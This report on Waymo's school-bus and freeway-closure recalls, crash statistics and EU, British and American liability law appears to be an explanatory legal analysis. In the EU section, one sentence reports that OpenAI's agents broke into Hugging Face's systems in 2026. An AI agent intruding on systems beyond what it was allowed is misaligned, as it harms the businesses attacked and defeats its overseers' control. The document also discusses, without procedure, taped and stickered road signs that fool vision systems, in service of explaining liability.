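On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the error to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the road.

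The car had therefore recognised the bus and begun to yield. The situation was also common, since school buses stop on city streets every school day. The feature became dangerous only when an update changed a different part of the software. Replaying recorded bus stops with the August release would have been an obvious check, but it would have revealed the problem only if the recordings included a stop where the new software classified the car as blocking the bus.

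Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. School officials had counted more violations by its cars, though not necessarily from the same cause. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six.

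Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned to file a recall for its software fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to the recall but kept its cars running. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

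The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. The fix may still have had some effect, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. But the recall had not ended the behaviour, either because the fix was incomplete or because the cars also passed buses for some other reason. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

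### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began in Phoenix in April 2026, when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

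Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is a failure of perception. The version NHTSA received on 17 June described improvements still to come. By 29 June every driverless car had new software meant to make it recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down inside them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

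The cars then did it again. The table combines the June report with later figures from the November recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Known entries into closed lanes or zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
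| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | New limits, a recall and a software update; freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | No new limit before the next three |
| 9 November | 3 | California's order of 11 November, a nationwide pause and another recall |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, cited two incidents. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it.

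The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV stressed that the entries had continued after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps. The order covers only California, despite the headline, but Waymo chose to extend the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City rides continue, as do freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. To regain freeway permission, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

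Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, and even a maker that had overlooked them would have known about the problem after April. If a car had hit a road worker in November, the worker's lawyer could have used the June report to show that Waymo foresaw almost exactly that harm. Waymo could answer that it had responded each time and that closures vary too much to test every layout. That answer is reasonable for the first incidents but weaker for the autumn ones, because the company had already stopped freeway driving twice and could have done so again after the first few entries in October.

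On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars over closed lanes. Waymo has no software fix yet, so the cars stay off freeways.

### An officer who went out of view

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

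The car apparently stopped following an instruction once it could no longer see the person who gave it. Some of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a stop sign in memory after it had disappeared. A hand signal is harder to store because it applies only until the officer gives another one, but it is highly foreseeable that a lorry or a pedestrian will pass in front of an officer at a busy junction. Waymo had itself used a police officer directing traffic as an example of what its vision-language model could interpret. The company finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

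### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo sets these failures against its overall record. By its count, the cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this amounts to 841 fewer crashes. The percentage comes from a simple ratio:

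reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' injury crashes per mile)

If the 841 injury crashes avoided are 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. The rates are 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo.

Waymo has to report its own crashes to NHTSA, so its crash count is fairly reliable. It estimates the human crash rate from police records in the cities where it operates, then adjusts for unreported crashes and for the streets its cars use. Both adjustments matter. A busy city centre, for example, has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, including those in which someone ran into a stationary Waymo.

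IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, made its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Those rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes. Chance alone could easily move a count of that size by a quarter in either direction, but even a quarter more crashes would leave a reduction of about 60%.

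Waymo's crash-rate advantage over human drivers varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but the error would have to be very large to eliminate a threefold difference in crash rates.

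### Whether a good average excuses a particular failure

Neither comparison includes cases where a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Even if such errors did cause crashes, the average might barely change. Suppose one in every thousand miles driven by Waymo's cars was beside freeway roadworks, and they had injury crashes there at ten times the usual human rate, or 38 per million miles. Road workers would be in serious danger, but this would add only about 0.04 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.7, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

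The main argument for judging the system by its average safety is that people would still travel without it. By Waymo's figures, each million miles shifted from its cars to human drivers would cause about three more injury crashes. A regulator who took the whole fleet off the road over how its cars handle school buses would probably do more harm than good.

But a car can have a defect without having to be taken off the road. A carmaker has to replace a faulty airbag even if its cars have the best crash record on the market, because the replacement still makes them safer. The question, in the language of the 1975 wheels case, is what counts as a comparable part. Waymo's statistics compare its software with human drivers, whereas a recall compares it with a repaired version, as does the risk-utility test when it calls for a reasonable alternative design. In the school bus case, an injured child's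 lawyer could have pointed to the previous version of the software as that alternative, since by Waymo's own account the behaviour first appeared with the August release.

A software fault can also affect many cars at once. Seven Waymo cars ignored cones on the same day because they shared the same software, whereas human drivers who ignore cones mostly do so separately and for their own reasons. A bad update can give every car in the fleet a new fault within weeks. The people exposed to such a fault may not be the ones who gain most from the fleet's good average safety record, although a road worker also benefits from safer traffic on the way home.

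The freeway ban is a harder case, since Waymo has no repair to offer and its former passengers now travel the same freeways with human drivers. Whether the ban causes more injuries than it prevents depends on Waymo's crash rate on freeways, which may be quite different from its overall rate, and on how often a car that enters a closed lane hits someone. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 11. The DMV had good reason not to wait for a larger sample, because people were working on foot beside cars at freeway speed.

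An average safety record should carry more weight when a repair for one situation makes another worse. A car that braked for everything resembling a cone would enter fewer closed lanes, but other drivers would rear-end it more often. If a maker could show that its version caused fewer injuries in total, it would be unfair to call the design defective because of the injuries that remained. The school bus repair involved no such trade-off. Waymo's software now prioritizes staying stopped over getting out of the way, and the worst likely result is a slight delay for a bus.

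## No-fault liability in the European Union and the reform proposed for Britain

A recall repairs cars but does not compensate the people they have already injured. In the European Union, the main law on compensation for defective products will soon be the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Cars sold earlier generally stay under the old rules.

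Two invented accidents help show how no-fault liability works. In one, somebody uses black tape to turn the 3 on a 30 km/h sign into an 8, and a driverless car reads 80, speeds up and hits a cyclist. In the other, a driverless car runs into a hay cart at dusk and injures the farmer driving the cart. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the car's training pictures contained no hay carts and its makers never tested it with one.

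### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under Article 4 of the directive, software is a product whether it comes on a device, by download or as an online service. A company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer, so the cyclist could sue both the carmaker and the firm that supplied a defective sign-reading model. Each can be liable for the whole loss. If the carmaker is outside the EU, the cyclist can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

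The rules exempt free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a carmaker that builds such software into a car is liable for its defects. A digital service that the car needs for one of its functions, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, counts as a component if the carmaker controls it.

The directive also covers products that a company builds for its own use and puts into service without selling, which would include a fleet of driverless taxis like Waymo's. American strict liability is hard to apply to a prototype like the one Uber was testing in Tempe, but the directive might cover it if a court accepted that testing on public roads is use "in the course of a commercial activity".

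Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not cover property used only for work, so the farmer could claim for a broken leg but perhaps not for the damaged cart.

### How a court decides whether the car is defective

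Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever a particular buyer believes. This is close to the American consumer-expectations test, and the article doesn't require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and mandatory safety and cybersecurity requirements.

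Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The directive's preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the articles, gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. It also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker could therefore not escape liability just by telling drivers in the manual to stay alert.

The cyclist has a good argument. People often deface road signs, and the public can reasonably expect a car not to drive at 80 km/h through a 30 zone because of one strip of tape. The case would be harder if the attacker had used an infrared pattern that no driver could see. The maker would then argue that the public can't expect a car to withstand every attack a specialist might devise. Article 7 sets no threshold for how sophisticated an attack must be for that argument to succeed.

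The reference to cybersecurity may help the cyclist less than it seems to. Under the preamble, a product can be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, for example if it fails to meet safety-related cybersecurity requirements. For cars, the main requirements are in UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires makers to identify and manage cyber risks, but it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Someone who puts tape on a sign doesn't touch those components. The same difficulty arises under ISO/SAE 21434. The cyclist would probably do better to rely on what the public expects than on a breach of the regulation.

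The farmer would have to persuade the court that a driverless car should slow down for a large object it can't identify, and could argue that a competent driver who had never seen a hay cart would still brake. *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, identifies a problem with this kind of reasoning. The usual test of defect concerns a fixed condition, such as a cracked part, but products with AI components exhibit behaviour. The law holds people and companies to standards of behaviour but has had none for products.

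The directive's preamble says that the public can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent "hazardous product behaviour", and that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This passage is about products that learn or gain features after sale. A maker whose model stays fixed between updates could argue that the passage does not apply, though the farmer could still rely on the general test.

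Two further rules limit the use of hindsight. A product isn't defective solely because a better one exists or appears later, so the farmer can't win merely by showing that a rival's car recognises hay carts. A court must consider a recall, but the recall alone doesn't create a presumption of defect.

### Obtaining the evidence

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In many European countries, civil courts have had much weaker powers than American ones to make a party hand over documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.

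The cyclist could ask for the camera frames from the last seconds before the crash, the software version, and any tests on worn or altered signs. The lists of triggering conditions that engineers write under ISO 21448 and emails from researchers who had reported similar attacks would also be relevant. The farmer would want to know what the car detected and how it classified the cart. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the raw evidence is a recording from dozens of sensors.

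If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. If this rule had applied in the Key Largo case, Tesla's failure to hand over crash data could by itself have shifted the burden of proof to the company.

### Presumptions in technically difficult cases

Article 10 contains other presumptions, all of which the maker can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The farmer could argue that a car driving into a large cart is just as obvious a malfunction. The maker would answer that every part worked as designed. Under the preamble, this rule also seems to apply only to defects that nobody could seriously dispute.

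The presumption for complex cases is likely to matter more. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold after disclosure:

- proving the point would be excessively difficult for the claimant, especially because of technical or scientific complexity
- the claimant shows that the point is likely

The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such complexity. A claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the AI system works.

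Suppose a country's courts normally require a judge to be about 90% sure of a fact, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that a perception error caused the crash with the hay cart. The farmer would lose under the usual standard. With the presumption, 60% would probably be enough, and the maker would have to prove another cause, such as a sudden mechanical failure. The directive does not give a number for "likely", so national courts may differ on the threshold.

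This helps with facts more than with judgements about how safe a car should be. After disclosure, both sides may agree that the camera read 80 because of the tape. They would then argue over whether the public is entitled to expect a car to cope with taped signs, which has little to do with the complexity of the software. The presumption therefore helps the farmer, who may not know why the car failed, more than the cyclist.

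### Whether published research defeats the development-risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e), a maker can escape liability for a defective product by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and, according to the preamble, refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew.

The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the 1985 version of the defence in 1997, in a case that the European Commission brought against the United Kingdom. It held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's Advocate General had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to read. By contrast, most research on attacks against road-sign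 recognition is free to read online in English, and researchers have sent their findings directly to several carmakers.

A maker could still argue that nobody had tried this strip of tape on this model. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tried failed on production cars, which gives that argument some support, so a published attack on one system doesn't prove that another has the same flaw. But the defence depends on whether the flaw was discoverable, and a maker with full access to its own model can search for damaging marks far more easily than an outsider.

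Courts have also tended to define broadly what must be undiscoverable for the defence to succeed. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For part of the period the claims covered, no test could identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to side airbags that had gone off without a collision, holding that the defence depends on the general risk in the chosen design rather than the fault in one car.

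On that reasoning, makers cannot use the defence for tape, stickers or projected images, because research on these attacks has been published, and they probably can no longer use it for infrared patterns. The defence covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it does not apply to a known defect that engineers cannot yet fully fix. A maker could still use it if an attack relied on an effect nobody had yet described. For a known kind of attack, a maker would do better to argue under Article 7 that an imperfect response is not a defect.

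The defence is also weak for the hay cart. The maker's test cars might have driven for years without meeting one, but engineers could have found the problem in an afternoon by putting a cart on a test track. They had the knowledge to run that test, even if they didn't think of it. The defence would be strongest for a rare combination of circumstances that no reasonable search, on the road or in simulation, could have found.

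Article 11 leaves some doubt about which date's knowledge counts. It refers to the time when the maker placed the product on the market "or" the period in which it controlled the product, and a maker remains in control as long as it can supply software updates. If a car goes on sale in 2027 and researchers publish a new attack in 2030, the maker would prefer to be judged by what was known in 2027. The preamble doesn't settle the matter. Its first explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the injured person, but a later passage on states' power to remove the defence gives both times.

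Member states can remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by the date the new rules start to apply. Finland and Luxembourg had removed it for all products under the 1985 directive. A state may now pass a new law removing the defence only for specific categories of product, and must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could use this power for driverless cars, but this might change few results, because the defence already seems to cover little when a weakness is known.

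### Defects that arrive with an update, or for lack of one

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to avoid liability by showing that a product was probably not defective when they released it. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing update that was within the manufacturer's control. This rule covers defects like Waymo's school bus fault, which the company traced to a software release.

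The new directive makes a manufacturer liable if the lack of an update leaves a product unsafe, unless the owner failed to install an update that the manufacturer had supplied. It does not oblige anyone to supply updates. After McAfee's warning about taped speed signs, neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned to fix the cars already sold. A company that made the same choice about a car covered by the directive could not argue that the car had been safe by the standards of its release date. If engineers have no complete fix, the manufacturer could still send an update that restricts when or where the affected feature works.

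An injured person generally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. Routine updates don't restart the period, but a substantial modification does. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a different way. Under the preamble, a product modified this way counts as newly supplied on the day of the update. An older car could arguably come under the new rules if its maker later sent it software that let it drive itself.

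### When a vandal is partly to blame

Article 13 favours the cyclist most clearly. If a defect and a third party's actions both contribute to the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The preamble gives the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article covers any act or omission by a third party. The manufacturer must pay in full and can then try to recover money from whoever taped the sign, but it bears the loss if the police never find that person.

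The rule applies only if the car was defective, so the cyclist must first prove that it was less safe than the public may expect. The rule also doesn't help if the tape made no difference, for instance because the cyclist swerved in front of the car and it could not have stopped even at 30. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault. In the hay cart case no third party intervened, so a court could reduce the award only for the farmer's own fault, perhaps for driving without lights.

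The rule also affects crashes that don't involve a vandal. The Miami jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the victims' losses because the driver, McGee, was mainly at fault. McGee was a third party in relation to the two people beside the parked Tahoe, so under Article 13, a maker whose defective car had contributed to their injuries would owe them full compensation and could then make a claim against him. However, the directive provides no punitive damages, which make up most of the American judgment, and European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering.

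### The AI Act's rule on adversarial examples

The product liability directive does not mention adversarial examples, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for certain sensitive purposes or in the safety functions of regulated products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which would cover something like the hay cart, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

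Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the AI omnibus, which postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the omnibus as having thinned the Act and delayed a core part of it.

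Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, meaning models that authorities approve before sale. Article 2 of the Act exempts products under the vehicle approval regulations from nearly all of its duties. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for vehicles. Makers of software used as a safety component in road traffic management could therefore have a direct legal duty to make it resist adversarial inputs before carmakers have the same duty for their vehicles.

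Breach of a mandatory safety requirement leads to a presumption of defect, but the cyclist can't rely on Article 15 for this because it doesn't apply to the car. The cyclist could still cite it as a sign of what the public is entitled to expect of AI systems in general. The maker would reply that the legislature chose to regulate vehicles separately. If future vehicle rules required tests with altered signs, a breach of those rules could lead to the presumption.

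### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Stanciuc reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

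The withdrawal makes fairly little difference to the cyclist and the farmer, since the product liability directive gives them similar help and doesn't require them to prove fault. It matters more to someone who wants to sue a business that merely used an AI system, or whose harm falls outside the product rules, such as discrimination or a purely financial loss.

Recent incidents with AI agents drew attention back to liability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said several members of the European Parliament were concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. The product liability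 directive can do little for a hacked business because it compensates only natural persons.

In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the question. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

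The Commission's position is close to Kokalari's. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Uuk named Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

The charger comparison works less well for cars than for AI agents, because the new directive already treats a car's software much as it treats a charger. Kokalari's reply also has a gap, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured person no claim for damages.

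### What happens where national law is late

Member states must have laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Victims depend on those laws because, under long-standing decisions of the Court of Justice, a person can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. They could read a vague definition of "product" to include software, but they would struggle to create a new duty to disclose evidence. An injured person might instead claim compensation from the state for its delay.

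Outcomes will still differ between countries even if every country implements the directive on time, because national courts decide how much compensation an injury warrants and whether a driverless car that misreads a taped sign meets public expectations. The directive requires states to publish the final judgments of their higher courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. The first such judgments are probably years away.

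### British law as it stands

Britain left the EU before the new directive and still uses the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which Parliament passed to implement the 1985 directive. The Act also imposes liability without fault, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". On the usual reading, it covers AI only when the AI is part of something tangible. A carmaker would be liable for perception software installed in its car, while a firm that supplied the same software as a download might not be liable under the Act. The cyclist could still sue the carmaker, so this gap would matter most if the carmaker had gone out of business.

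In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on non-deliberate AI harms. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the Taskforce concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can generally deal with AI, so a fundamentally new framework is unnecessary. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not legally binding. The statement identifies an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs as one source of legal uncertainty. That unpredictability is a serious obstacle to a negligence claim, because the farmer would have to show the maker should have foreseen the failure.

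Most victims of self-driving car accidents can avoid this argument. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anybody's carelessness. The insurer would therefore have to compensate the cyclist, despite the tape, and the farmer, although either award could be reduced for their own negligence.

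The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the carmaker or the person who taped the sign. Companies still argue over whether there was a defect and whether it was undiscoverable, but they can afford experts, and the injured person has already been paid. The rule covers only vehicles that the authorities have recognised as able to drive themselves. It would not help someone hit by a car like McGee's, whose Autopilot required constant supervision, though that person could claim on the driver's ordinary insurance by proving careless driving.

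### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is reconsidering the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised the question of whether the definition of a product should include software. The Commission published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026, which its *Product liability* summarises. The table compares some of them with the present Act and the EU directive.

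| Issue | EU directive | British Act today | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or AI supplied by download | A product | Probably not a product | A product |
| Proof in very difficult cases | Rebuttable presumption of defect, causal link or both | The claimant must prove both | Rebuttable presumption of defect, and a mechanism for sharing risk |
| Development-risk defence | Available unless a state removes it | Available | Available, with changes to suit digital products |
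| Longest period for a claim | 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to emerge | 10 years | 25 years for latent harm; a new period after a substantial modification |
| Lost or corrupted data | Covered if private | Not covered | Covered |

The British presumption would apply where the evidential difficulties are "exceptional", while the EU directive uses the word "excessive". If British courts treated "exceptional" as a stricter test, fewer claimants would benefit. Machine learning makes proof difficult in a large share of cases about driverless cars, so a maker could argue that the difficulty is normal for such products, not exceptional.

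The defences to be kept include the development-risk defence, which the 1987 Act words more generously than the directive does. The Act refers to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission challenged this wording in 1997, but the Court of Justice dismissed the challenge because nothing showed that British courts would interpret it more leniently than the directive allowed. A carmaker might now use the phrase to argue that it should be judged by what other carmakers know, not by what academic security researchers know. That argument would not help much if researchers had reported the attack to the industry.

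### Objections from business, and the replies

Freshfields, a law firm that advises large companies, responded to the Law Commission's early questions in November 2025. In *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*, it warned that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive for investment and innovation. A presumption of defect could be particularly expensive for a company whose software is too complex for its own engineers to explain a particular error. The company might have to pay for accidents its product did not cause.

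Consumer organisations have argued that the injured person is less able than the producer to explain the error. While the EU was preparing its reform, BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer bodies, called for reversing the burden of proof and abolishing the development-risk defence. The directive did neither, and the British proposals are at least as cautious. The Law Commission found that claimants may have significant difficulty proving defect and causation, especially in complex technical cases. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports that an earlier Law Commission paper had also identified potential "liability gaps" in the current regime.

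In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability by contract to the businesses that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. For a misread sign, that is usually the company that trained the model or the one that decided how the car should act on its output. A taxi firm that bought the finished car would have little control over the model or how the car responds to it.

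The claim that reform would drive away investment is hard to test, because few cases under the 1987 Act have reached a reported judgment. The claim is also weaker for carmakers that export to the EU, because the EU directive will apply to every new car they sell there. Reform would have a larger effect on software firms that sell only in Britain and have so far been outside the Act.

Consultation on the proposals closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a new law.

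## A crash caused by an altered road sign under American law

Suppose somebody puts printed stickers on a stop sign where a side street meets a main road. People can still read the sign, but a driverless car fails to detect it, enters the intersection at 30 mph and hits a motorcyclist who has the right of way. The motorcyclist survives with $5 million in losses and needs to find somebody who can pay.

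No reported American decision seems to cover such a crash, which is unsurprising because nobody appears to have documented an injury from a sign attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the question of who is responsible when a machine is tricked might have to wait for a trial. For now, a court would have to reason from older cases about missing stop signs, hijacked planes and fertiliser bombs.

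### Homicide charges over missing stop signs

American prosecutors have charged people with homicide for disabling a stop sign. In *State v. Hallett*, Chief Justice Crockett (1980) describes a party at Kelly Hallett's home in Kearns, Utah, in September 1977. Hallett bent a stop sign down, and Betty Jean Carley, who could not see it, drove into the junction. Another car hit hers broadside, and she died in hospital a few hours later. According to Crockett, the state charged Hallett with manslaughter, but the trial judge found him guilty of the lesser offence of negligent homicide, a misdemeanour. Utah's Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

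A sticker vandal has a defence that Hallett lacked, because people can still read the sign. Negligent homicide generally requires a substantial risk of death that the accused should have noticed. Someone who scrawled on a sign could claim never to have heard of a car being fooled, and could point out that every human driver still stopped. The defence fails if the stickers have a pattern computed to hide the sign from a detector, since such a pattern has hardly any other use. The motorcyclist survived, so the charge here would be something like assault or reckless endangerment, but the argument about the vandal's state of mind would be much the same.

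Proving who altered a sign can be harder than proving that altering it was a crime. The National Registry of Exonerations recounts a 1996 Florida case in which a lorry killed three 18-year-olds at a junction where the stop sign was lying beside the road. Police charged three people who admitted stealing other signs in the area but denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years. One motorist had seen a lorry backing towards the sign the day before the crash, and other witnesses later said the sign had already been down for days.

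The appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to consider manslaughter. It still reversed the convictions in *Baillie v. State* because the prosecutor made improper closing remarks in what Judge Davis (2001) called an "extremely close case". Prosecutors then dropped the manslaughter charges.

Cameras could make the sticker case easier to solve. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers design learned systems to support investigations, by logging the right data and raising an alert when the system seems to be under attack. A fleet's recordings might show what day the stickers appeared, or even who put them up. They might also show that the company's cars had driven past the altered sign for a week without detecting the change, which would help the motorcyclist more than the company.

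### Whether tricking a camera counts as hacking

Federal prosecutors might also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Its offence of getting information from a computer without permission does not fit, because the vandal learns nothing from the car. A second offence is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage to a protected computer without authorization. Courts have treated even mobile phones as protected computers, so a driverless car would almost certainly qualify.

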